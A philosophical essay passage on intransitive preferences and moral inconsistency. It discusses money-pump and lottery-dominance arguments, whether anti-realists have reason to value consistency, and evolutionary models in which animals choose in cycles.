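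Rabinowicz had already described a similar puzzle in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, but there the person only misses a bonus, whereas here she pays for something she already had. The loss can be large. If she will always pay one more cent for a fruit she prefers, whatever the two fruits cost, the trader can add offers until the first one costs just over a million dollars, and by the same reasoning she accepts it. She would have to reason backward through about a hundred million offers to reach this conclusion. Gustafsson doesn't need the large sum, because he thinks that paying even a cent for what she could have kept shows that something is wrong.

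### Sticking to a plan

She could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It resembles Quinn's advice to the self-torturer, who was to pick a setting and stop there even though he would want to go on. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers six ways she might manage it:

- She follows the plan even though, at offer 3, she would prefer the pear. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against what one prefers all things considered.
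- She changes her preferences, so that she now likes apples best. This protects her money, but only because she has given up the cycle.
- She makes herself unable to accept the offers. Merely adopting a plan doesn't do this, and if she has some other way to tie her hands, she is no longer facing the same three offers.
- She has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that her overall preferences should already include it.
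- She cares about keeping to her plan, or about not being a money pump. Gustafsson thinks that her past decision gives her no reason to refuse a pear she now prefers, and compares caring about lost chances with worrying about money already spent.
- She follows the plan unless she prefers to depart from it. At offer 3 she does prefer to depart from it, so this doesn't help.

Gustafsson's reply to the fifth is the least convincing. He assumes that only what lies ahead can affect whether a choice is rational. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to arguments of this kind, but doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are acceptable.

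People care about what they have turned down, and Gustafsson allows some of this. He agrees that Maurice may treat staying at home as a worse option if it would make him a coward. Similarly, the woman could say that she minds being fickle. Gustafsson would then have to explain why it is reasonable to care about cowardice but not fickleness. That is a question about values, and he admits that his restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

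In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed defended cyclic preferences with a rule he called self-regulation. Roughly, someone with cyclic preferences should avoid any choice that could lead to a result she wouldn't pick from the full list of possible results, if she has an alternative. Here the possible results are a free apple, an apple that costs 10 cents, an orange and a pear. She would never pick the 10-cent apple, because she prefers the free apple to it and to everything she likes less than it. So she refuses offer 1, which could lead to the 10-cent apple, and avoids the fee.

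Gustafsson answers that the proof about offer 1 still applies to her, and that by her own preferences she was wrong to refuse. Ahmed responds that she still hasn't lost any money. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant because he is asking whether her preferences are rational, not whether they lose her money. But Ahmed's response is a good one for someone who only wants to know what it would cost to keep her cycle.

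Gustafsson also has a pump designed to work even on someone who follows Ahmed's rule. The woman has a ticket that gives her an equal chance of an apple, an orange or a pear. The trader will let her keep it and leave if she pays 10 cents. If she refuses, she draws her fruit, and he then offers to swap it for the fruit she prefers to it, for 20 cents. She will accept the swap whichever fruit she draws. Refusing therefore gives her the same chances of the three fruits but leaves her 20 cents poorer, so she would rather pay the 10 cents. Ahmed's rule can't stop her, because although she would prefer to keep the ticket for free, she can't avoid both losses.

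All these pumps spread the choices over time, and some philosophers have looked for a version in which everything happens at once. Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that such a version is no better, because counterparts of the objections to the earlier pumps apply to it.

### When nobody is offering trades

Gustafsson argues that if someone's preferences would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational now, even if she never faces that situation. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects, or that people often meet traders who could exploit their moral values, which rarely happens.

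Gustafsson's standard is demanding because it requires that a person's preferences not leave them open to exploitation in any possible world. Ruth Barcan Marcus required less of rules, which she counted as consistent if people could obey them all in some possible world. Someone who thinks two reasonable promises can conflict because a train is cancelled may also think preferences can be reasonable even if a clever trader could exploit the person who has them.

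A pump doesn't need a trader, though. The planner who prefers the small world to the crowded one, the crowded one to the mixed one, and the mixed one to the small one might have to vote on proposals in a fixed order. The first proposal is the small world with a pointless daily headache for everyone. If she rejects it, she votes on the crowded world and then on the mixed one, and if she rejects all three, she gets the small world without headaches. She can foresee that if she rejects the first proposal, she will choose the crowded world, which she likes less, so she votes for the headaches, and other people suffer because her preferences are cyclic.

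One objection is that nobody could arrange these choices. On one view of identity, a person could only have come into existence through the events that actually produced her, so different routes to the crowded world would produce different people. Gustafsson replies that this view is no more plausible than the claim that a person could only die in the way she actually will. Whoever is right, the example shows a possible cost, but few planners will ever face those votes.

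Money-pump arguments may also rule out more than many people want. Gustafsson uses them against gaps as well, so on his view Sartre's student would be irrational for having no ranking of his two duties. In the simplest version of that argument, a person with a gap may make the losing trades but doesn't have to, so Gustafsson needs further premises, which one can reject while accepting his case against cycles. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the method to people who would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones. Many people find that preference sensible and could take this as a reason to distrust the method.

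Another objection is that an endless series of offers could make even someone with ordinary preferences lose money. Each offer gives her more money, but if she accepts them all, she has to return everything and pay extra. Gustafsson replies that if rationality required her to accept every offer, she would foresee the loss at the first one and refuse it.

Even a successful money pump doesn't show which of the planner's judgements is false. A successful defence of cyclic preferences also wouldn't show that "morally better than" can be cyclic. *Better than* argues that we could keep assuming it isn't, even if rational preferences sometimes are.

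### A cycle turned into a two-way preference

A different argument needs no fees and only one choice. Suppose someone's preferences form a cycle of four fruits:

apples ≻ oranges ≻ pears ≻ grapes ≻ apples

She can enter one of two lotteries. The first gives her an even chance of an apple or a pear, and the second an even chance of an orange or some grapes. We can compare the prizes in two ways.

| Pairing | First lottery | Second lottery | She prefers |
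|---|---|---|---|
| One way | Apple | Orange | Apple |
| One way | Pear | Grapes | Pear |
| The other way | Apple | Grapes | Grapes |
| The other way | Pear | Orange | Orange |

If we pair the apple with the orange and the pear with the grapes, the first lottery has the better prize in both pairs. If we pair the apple with the grapes and the pear with the orange, the second lottery does. So she should prefer each lottery to the other. Carlsmith adapts this argument from one of Huemer's. It matters because a person with a cycle could still say which of any two options she would choose, but now she has two conflicting answers about which lottery to choose.

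The argument needs a strong form of dominance. Under this principle, when two lotteries each have equally likely prizes, the first is better if we can pair its prizes with the second's, using each prize once, so that the first has the preferred prize in every pair. Without the requirement to use each prize once, an even chance of winning $2 or losing $100 would count as better than an even chance of $0 or $1, because $2 is better than both $0 and $1.

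This principle combines two ideas. One is that a lottery is better than another if it gives a better prize however the coin lands. The other is that only the prizes and their chances matter, not which side of the coin gives which prize. A defender of cycles can reject either idea.

Suppose she keeps the first principle and rejects the second. One lottery gives her an apple on heads and a pear on tails, and the other gives her an orange on heads and grapes on tails. She prefers the apple-and-pear lottery. If we swap the orange and the grapes, she prefers the other one. If each lottery has its own coin, there are four possible pairs of prizes, and each lottery gives the prize she prefers in two of them. She never has to prefer each lottery to the other, but she has to care which prize goes with heads.

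On Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, what matters about an outcome depends on what we compare it with, so it may matter which prize she would otherwise have had. But this leads to strange results when the planner has to choose a policy with an uncertain outcome. Suppose the roll of a die determines which of her three worlds comes about.

| Roll | Policy X | Policy Y | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
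| 1 or 2 | Crowded | Small | Y |
| 3 or 4 | Mixed | Crowded | Y |
| 5 or 6 | Small | Mixed | Y |

Policy Y is better than policy X on every roll, although both give each world a one-in-three chance. Shifting the worlds once more gives a third policy that is better than Y on every roll, and X is better than the third policy on every roll. The planner would then have a cycle of policies that differ only in which roll leads to which world.

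In Gustafsson's version of this conflict, which draws on the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, Policy Y also makes everyone slightly worse off, but not by enough to change any of the three preferences. Y is still better than X on every roll, yet it offers the same chances as X of the same worlds, each made slightly worse.

The planner could avoid these results by saying that only the chances matter, so that X is better than the costly version of Y. She would then have to reject a policy that gives a better world however the die lands. She could keep her cycle of worlds, but she would give up a principle that seems at least as obvious as Benign Addition.

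For moral values, this argument is stronger than the money pump because nobody has to exploit the planner or make her a series of offers, and real policies nearly always have uncertain results. The argument doesn't prove that she must give up her cycle, but it makes it harder for her to confine the cycle to one part of her thinking and reason normally about everything else.

### The price of becoming consistent

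People who make money pump arguments often present consistency as a way to save money without giving anything up. The woman with the apple, for example, could have saved 30 cents just by refusing to keep trading. Carlsmith used to like this argument but now thinks it leaves out what she would lose by refusing.

She prefers pears to apples, oranges to pears, and apples to oranges, so whichever fruit she keeps, she goes against one of her preferences. These are her real preferences, and she may care about each of them more than she cares about 30 cents. A method for breaking the cycle can pick the weakest preference to override, but she still loses something. The planner might have to give up her conviction that a small, happy world is better than a crowded one, and it isn't obvious that avoiding a modest fee is worth that.

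Carlsmith adds that people seldom meet a true money pump, so someone who wants more money or influence might gain more from practising public speaking than from making her values consistent. He also suspects that the argument is circular. We can say whether a person does better or worse once we know what she wants, but here we are asking what she should want.

One reply treats each of her preferences as an agent with its own aims, so that all of them could gain from a bargain. Carlsmith thinks this picture is often useful, but that in a case like hers it assumes the preferences have more structure than they need to. Because she prefers apples to oranges, she takes the apple when she has to choose between the two, but this preference doesn't require her to collect as many apples as possible. Treated as an agent, it would therefore have nothing to trade.

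Carlsmith is right that becoming consistent means giving something up, but keeping inconsistent values can require the same sacrifice. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. When all three fruits are available, she has to go against one of her preferences whichever she takes. When only two are available, she can always follow her preference. If she instead ranks apples first, oranges second and pears third, she goes against her old preference whenever she chooses between apples and pears, which is one of the three possible pairs. How much she loses by becoming consistent therefore depends on the choices she expects to face. Someone who judges moral cases two at a time loses more than someone who has to pick one policy from a long list.

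The same applies to the mother on the hospital committee. If she decides that the sicker child should always have the bed, she weakens a loyalty that matters to her in the rest of her life. But if she keeps both convictions and changes her mind every hour, both children may miss treatment while the staff move the bed. No trader is involved, and the delay is much more serious than losing 10 cents. She could avoid it by making one decision and sticking to it, even if she still believed the other choice was right too.

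### Whether to become less consistent

The researcher Katja Grace asks why a money pump should make anyone more consistent. The woman has paid 30 cents and got her apple back, which looks like a loss, but each of her three trades was also an improvement by her own standards. Grace asks why the woman should change her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

The problem is clearest with prices. Suppose someone thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. She is willing to buy one for $2 and sell it for $1, which leaves her a dollar poorer after two trades she considered fair. She is equally willing to do the reverse and gain a dollar. By repeating such trades, she could move between any two sums of money without making a trade she minded. If she also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then by her values it is worth both one apple and two apples.

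Grace suggests that someone with inconsistent values implicitly values everything equally, though she isn't sure this holds for every kind of inconsistency. If it does, the person can say it would be better to become more consistent, but can also say it would be better to become less consistent. Grace compares this with logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

As Grace says, people who are slightly inconsistent don't seem to think that everything is worth the same, and her impression is that they become more consistent over time. One reason may be that many of them want to. Most participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment wanted their choices to be transitive, and few wanted the opposite. A person who accepts transitivity as a rule has a reason to become more consistent rather than less.

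That reason comes from something she already values, and the money pump only shows her where she has fallen short of it. The mother may not share it. She may want to remain someone who feels the pull of both children, and she could know exactly what she loses through her indecision and still not want to give it up.

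## Whether it matters that values were invented or evolved

If there are moral truths, it may not matter whether the mother wants to become more consistent. A realist who accepts all three claims about the drowning child has at least one false belief, because contradictory claims can't all be true. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett remarked in 1998 that this makes it easy for realists to say what is wrong with inconsistency. People who deny that any morality can be true need a different explanation of what is wrong with it.

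Zhao quotes Bennett's remark and doubts that anti-realists can answer it well enough to justify ambitious moral theories like utilitarianism, which derive every duty from one principle and overrule many ordinary judgements. Defenders of these theories value them for being consistent, simple and deep. A theory is deep if its principles explain verdicts about particular cases instead of listing them. Zhao argues that a realist can treat all three features as signs of truth, but that an anti-realist has no comparable reason to care about them.

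### Why a realist can value simplicity

A theory has to be consistent to be true, but it is less obvious why a true theory should be simple. Zhao borrows an argument from the philosopher of science Elliott Sober. If two students hand in identical essays, their teacher will conclude that they worked together, because the match would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. Similarly, injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness all seem wrong. Each may break a separate duty, or all three may be wrong because they cause suffering. The second explanation makes it less surprising that all three are wrong.

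Zhao supports this by counting possibilities. If a separate duty governs each of ten kinds of act, each kind could have turned out wrong or permissible, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. If a single feature makes acts wrong and there are ten candidates for that feature, there are at most ten patterns. The pattern we find therefore had about a 1 in 10 chance on the single-feature theory and a 1 in 1,024 chance on the separate-duties theory. Someone who began by thinking the separate-duties theory 50 times as likely should end up thinking the single-feature theory about twice as likely.

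These numbers favour the simple theory too much. They depend on the assumption that a believer in separate duties would have been as ready to judge injuring people permissible as wrong, and hardly anyone would be. They also depend on all ten of our judgements being true. Zhao allows that some judgements may be mistaken, and says that a realist must then weigh a theory's simplicity against how many judgements it contradicts and how likely those are to be false. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought our main duties were as evident as mathematical axioms, so he kept them all. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, suspects that many moral intuitions come from bias, and is much readier to overrule them.

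Because Zhao defines realism broadly, the argument also works better for some realists than for others. Someone who thinks moral truth depends on what her society accepts can agree that contradictory claims aren't all true. But if her society's customs are complicated and disorderly, she has little reason to expect a few simple principles to underlie them.

Some anti-realists, known as quasi-realists, think moral claims express attitudes but still find a use for phrases like "morally true". Zhao doubts that they can use the realist's argument, which requires different degrees of confidence in moral claims. Someone can disapprove of murder more strongly than theft, but the strength of her disapproval seems to reflect how bad she thinks murder is, not how sure she is that it's wrong. Zhao admits that quasi-realists have solved hard problems before and may solve this one.

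### What an anti-realist can say instead

The most natural reply is that an inconsistent morality fails to serve its practical purpose because it doesn't give people clear guidance. Zhao reports that the philosopher Allan Gibbard argued this in 1995. If a hospital's rules require a committee both to give a bed to the sicker child and not to, the committee can't follow them.

Zhao objects to practical defences of this kind on several grounds. Convenience seems to be the wrong sort of reason for a moral belief, since nobody would justify killing one person to save five by saying that the theory permitting it is easy to use. It is also unclear how much weight convenience should have. A realist can compare simplicity with faithfulness to ordinary judgements by asking how much each raises the chance that a theory is true. An anti-realist lacks that common measure, and so might be entitled to use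 simplicity only to break ties. Finally, ordinary morality is messy but not very inconvenient. People judge most everyday cases quickly and without effort, whereas a utilitarian has to estimate the consequences of everything she might do. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have themselves recommended simpler rules for daily use.

These objections weaken the case for simplicity more than the case for consistency. Knowing that most moral judgements are easy doesn't help the committee, and Zhao grants that dilemmas occur in everyday life. Even before deciding how much convenience is worth, the committee can see that it can't follow its rules. Gibbard's point is sound, but it applies only where people need guidance, since someone whose principles conflict only in cases she will never face can always follow them.

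An anti-realist could also appeal to fairness. If she blames Tom for breaking a promise, it would be unfair not to blame Jane for doing the same in the same circumstances. Shelly Kagan's ban on unexplained moral distinctions applies this idea to principles. Zhao replies that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that Kagan's own theory rests on an unexplained distinction between doing the most good and doing less. If a theory may contain one such distinction, we need a reason why it may not contain several. People may also be surer of some distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it, than of the ban.

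Bennett himself wanted to live by general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao doesn't object to this as a personal taste, but points out that moral judgements also apply to other people. If all your friends want to go to the park together, you shouldn't insist that everyone go to the cinema. Similarly, liking tidy theories wouldn't justify condemning people who refuse to kill one person to save five.

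This is a fair objection to condemning others, but the mother who wants her own conduct to make sense isn't condemning anybody. The objection also applies to people with no interest in theory. If there are no moral truths, someone who blames others because of an intuition that those others don't share is imposing on them too.

Zhao's conclusion is milder than his arguments might lead readers to expect. He thinks that even without moral truths, people will have reason to revise their judgements when inconsistencies become "unwieldy", or when they notice they have relied on a distinction they don't endorse. He denies only that this would justify abandoning large parts of ordinary morality for the sake of a theory. An anti-realist who wants to resolve one painful conflict about a hospital bed can therefore agree with nearly everything he says.

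### Seeing what one is doing

On Carlsmith's account, consistency limits which policies a person can have, whatever she wants, so he doesn't defend it as a taste or a convenience. An anti-realist who examines her values learns which of the combinations she hoped for are impossible.

He describes doing this with the judgements that lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined the parts of himself that cared about each judgement sitting at one table and admitting that they wouldn't all get what they wanted. He didn't try to decide which judgement to give up. Afterwards he felt freer, which people don't usually expect from an impossibility theorem. None of the judgements seemed obvious to him any more, and he liked one of them, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, less than before.

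Other values are possible to live by, but the person who claims them doesn't actually hold them. Carlsmith's example is a man who writes that all men are created equal and helps to found a country on that principle, while owning slaves. His principle is consistent, and he could live by it, but he doesn't. Pointing this out corrects his mistake about himself, but doesn't by itself show that he should free anyone. Someone who says only that her values are complicated, and follows her intuitions case by case, avoids this kind of mistake because she never claims anything definite. But Carlsmith thinks this leaves her vulnerable, because whatever produced her intuitions may have shaped them to promote something she would reject if she saw it clearly.

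This is a better reason for an anti-realist to examine her values than a fondness for neat principles, but it doesn't require her values to be transitive. The planner can rank her three worlds in a circle without being deceived about herself. Once she has a rule for choosing when all three are available, she can describe her whole policy truthfully even though her preferences are still cyclic.

Self-knowledge does not favour simple values either. A person who cares about many things will understand herself better through a long description than a short one, and Carlsmith warns against distorting oneself to be easier to describe. He values self-examination highly but says it competes with other good uses of time, such as jogging.

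### If people invented morality

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no objective values, so people have to make a morality rather than discover one. Part of his case was that moral codes vary between societies. Huemer cites Mackie on this point and gives the example of a survey of cultures in which 1,045 societies practised at least occasional polygamy and 186 were exclusively monogamous.

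Even if people invented morality, they can't simply remake it without the conflicts, as a legislature can amend its laws, because they already care about things and announcing new rules won't change that. In Carlsmith's example, nobody can come to love eating bricks by declaring that he does. The mother can adopt an impartial rule for the committee, but she will still want to save her child. She also needs the other members to accept her rule, since a morality that only its inventor follows can't settle disputes.

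In mathematics, assuming that for any description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it leads to a contradiction, though the assumption once seemed safe. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Mathematicians have to drop the assumption whether they think people invented sets or discovered them. Yet Huemer notes that most people who consider the assumption still find it intuitive, even when they know it is false. People who invented a morality may likewise repeal one of its principles and still find it intuitive.

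Huemer thinks anti-realists can revise morality only a little. If right and wrong depend on a society's norms or a person's own attitudes, anti-realists can at most look for the consistent system closest to the norms or attitudes they started with. A realist can say that some of those attitudes are biased because they lead people away from the moral truth, but an anti-realist has no such truth to appeal to. Huemer, a realist who welcomes revision, thus agrees with Zhao about what anti-realists can't do.

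Even so, an inventor has more freedom than "the closest consistent system" suggests, because a cycle of equally strong preferences has several closest orderings. The mother would have the most freedom to stipulate a rule if her two convictions were equally strong, but any rule she chose would then also seem most arbitrary to her.

### Why natural selection can favour a cycle

Natural selection does not necessarily remove inconsistent preferences, even though an animal that kept swapping one fruit for another would waste energy. Selection depends on how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, and an animal can do well at both without a single ranking behind its choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules of behaviour may work well in the environment where they evolved, and that some of them may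 work very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory.

In some models, an animal does best by choosing in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Veit describes one such model from Houston, McNamara and Steer's *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007). An animal has to get through the winter without starving or being eaten. It can feed in three ways, which yield equally nutritious food but differ in danger and in the chance of finding food. When the animal is neither full nor starving, its best strategy can include a cycle, because an option it turns down today may be insurance against bad luck later.

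Such insurance can produce a cycle, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an animal will starve unless it eats once in the next two days. After eating, it can stay safely at home.

| Place | Chance of finding food | Chance of meeting a deadly predator |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 100% | 20% |
| Hedge | 50% | 20% |
| Thicket | 20% | 0% |

Each time, only two of the places are available, the same two on both days. The animal has to visit one of them each day until it has eaten.

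- With the meadow and the hedge, it survives 80% of the time if it starts in the meadow, and 72% if it starts at the hedge.
- With the hedge and the thicket, it survives 56% of the time if it starts at the hedge, and 52% if it starts in the thicket.
- With the thicket and the meadow, it survives 84% of the time if it starts in the thicket, and 80% if it starts in the meadow.

These figures assume that an animal still hungry on the second day then goes to the better of its two places. Its best first choices form a cycle:

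meadow ≻ hedge ≻ thicket ≻ meadow

The thicket is worth trying first only if the animal can fall back on the meadow tomorrow. If it had to eat today, it would rank the meadow first, the hedge second and the thicket last, so there would be no cycle.

The cycle disappears if we compare plans instead of places. "Thicket today, then the meadow if still hungry" gives the best chance of survival, at 84%, and we can rank the other plans below it by the same measure. Veit draws a similar lesson from the philosopher Samir Okasha, that we should judge the strategy and not each choice on its own. The foraging models therefore fit best with the view that inconsistency lies in the description. The animal has one aim throughout, to stay alive, so the models don't show that evolution would give a creature aims that form a cycle.

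The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* makes a similar point about time, using a later model. In its example, an animal trying to gain energy as fast as possible may do best to choose an orange over a banana, a banana over an apple, and an apple over an orange. This can happen because the fruits take different times to eat and the food available now is a clue to what will be available soon, so the best choice depends on more than the two fruits in front of the animal.

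Researchers have found cycles in real animals too. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that tiny worms preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers traced the cycle to the workings of single sensory neurons, so it may be a side effect of how the worms detect smells and not a useful strategy. It didn't come from combining the preferences of worms with different rankings, as in Condorcet's paradox.

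But many animals choose consistently. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists studies that found transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and even slime moulds. Male fruit flies choosing between pairs of females from ten inbred strains ranked all ten without a cycle. Some reported inconsistencies may be the observer's mistakes. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* explains that an option's value depends partly on the animal's state, so a change in hunger, for example, can look like a change in preference.

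We can't tell from the fact that a value evolved whether it fits with a person's other values. A mother's love for her child and her sense of fairness may each have helped her ancestors, but few of those ancestors had to divide hospital beds between their own children and strangers.

### Whether evolved intuitions deserve less trust

Huemer thinks that a realist should be suspicious of moral intuitions that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Evolution can still produce reliable faculties such as eyesight, because an animal that sees where the predators are is more likely to escape. True beliefs about the world help creatures reach their goals, but values determine which goals they pursue. Parents who cared most about their own children would have left more descendants whether or not such favouritism was morally right.

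Huemer is suspicious of several intuitions, including that people owe much more to their own families than to others, that loyalty to one's own society is a virtue, and that human interests count for vastly more than animals' interests. The mother's special concern for her child is therefore one of the first judgements he would question.

Others have used similar explanations to choose between conflicting judgements. Peter Singer thinks physical closeness improperly affects people's judgements about whom they must help, which would explain why they condemn someone who ignores the nearby child but excuse the buyer of the suit. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people object to pushing a man in front of a trolley largely because of an automatic emotional reaction to close-range violence, and that we have little reason to trust this reaction in such an unusual case. Both arguments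 favour saving more lives over following the intuition.

But as Huemer says, explaining where a judgement came from only removes support for it. If evolution explains why people think incest is wrong, that is a reason not to rely on the feeling, but not evidence that incest is permissible. Singer also needs the judgement that distance doesn't matter, which is itself an intuition. A sceptic could accept his explanation without drawing any conclusion about the suit, especially since Singer's principles seem to require people to give away nearly everything they own.

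Huemer answers the sceptic by sorting intuitions, using tests much like his five questions about when to revise one. He is also wary of intuitions that flatter or benefit the person who has them. He trusts "formal" intuitions most, such as the transitivity of "better than" and the principle that if each of two acts is wrong, doing both is wrong. He thinks evolution is unlikely to have biased people about such abstract matters, because our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning.

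He uses an example to show how a formal principle can conflict with an ordinary moral judgement. Many people think it is wrong, at least sometimes, to harm one person to give another a slightly greater benefit. Suppose two such acts would affect Ann and Ben as follows.

| Action | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

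Each act is wrong by this standard, but together they benefit both people. Someone could reply by giving up the ban on such harms, by denying that two wrong acts must be wrong together, or by saying that the second act no longer counts as a harm once she has decided to do the first. Huemer is inclined to give up the ban, but says each reply needs more study.

His formal intuitions are less neutral than he suggests. One of them is that adding something valuable to a state of affairs makes it better if nothing else gets worse. If a happy life is valuable, this supports adding happy people to the world, which anyone who ranks worlds by average welfare denies. The intuition is therefore a substantial claim about value, much closer to Benign Addition than to logic.

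Transitivity might also seem certain only because people learned it from lengths and weights and then extended it too far, a mistake Huemer warns that people make with other abstract principles. He replies that people readily give up many other generalisations when they hear a counterexample, but call a case against transitivity a paradox. This shows that they are attached to the principle, but people can also be attached to a false one, as in the example of sets.

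### When every value has a history

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that the problem is too widespread for sorting to solve. If natural selection influenced nearly all our values, the judgements we use to correct our biases have the same source as the judgements we want to correct. In a passage that Huemer quotes, she compares moral reflection to sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools. A moral realist could say that selection happened to lead our ancestors towards the moral truth, but that would be a very unlikely coincidence. The realist could instead say that our ancestors survived because they recognised the truth. But loving their children would have helped their family line survive whether or not they recognised any moral truth, so the explanation doesn't need one.

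Huemer replies that people can learn from unreliable sources if the sources agree. Suppose six witnesses see a getaway car, and two report the same number plate while the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but a detective can be confident in the number that two of them gave, because two witnesses are very unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Similarly, even if only a third of our moral intuitions are accurate, we might identify them because they fit together.

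Agreement among witnesses supports their story only if they haven't spoken to each other. Moral intuitions that evolved together are more like witnesses who rehearsed, because their agreement could come from a common origin and not from the truth. Huemer can reply that evolution would have biased our intuitions in particular directions, so we can rely on those that did nothing to help our ancestors reproduce. That is reasonable if there are enough of them to build a morality on, and if each is more reliable than a guess to begin with, as witnesses must also be for their agreement to count as evidence.

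Street herself concluded that we should reject realism. If our values don't have to match a separate moral truth, learning that one of them evolved doesn't show that it is mistaken. People can still criticise a value, but only by appealing to other things they value.

Carlsmith gives an example of such criticism. A woman eating pork hears about a man who keeps his dog for months in a crate where it can't turn over, and who plans to cut its throat and eat it. She is horrified. Then she remembers that farmers keep pigs in much the same way, and finds she doesn't much care. She imagines a hippopotamus in the crate and is horrified again. After more of these tests, she concludes that she cares about the animals her culture taught her to care about.

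A realist might call this a bias and tell her to start caring about pigs. Carlsmith thinks an anti-realist can't assume it is one, since everything she cares about came from somewhere. Her attitudes aren't inconsistent either, because "I care about the animals that my culture protects" is a policy she could follow for the rest of her life. But she can ask what horrified her about the dog. If it was the dog's suffering, she may decide that a pig's suffering counts too, and stop eating pork even if she never feels much for pigs. Carlsmith thinks this decision would be part of what makes it true that she cares about pigs.

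The mother can question her own values in the same way, but what she should conclude from their origins depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, Huemer's advice is to distrust her preference for her own child, because natural selection would produce just such a preference, and to give more weight to her impartial judgement. If there aren't, the preference's origin doesn't count against it, and her sense of fairness may have evolved too. She would then have to ask which of the two she is prepared to stand by, knowing where both came from, and she may find that she would be ashamed to abandon either.
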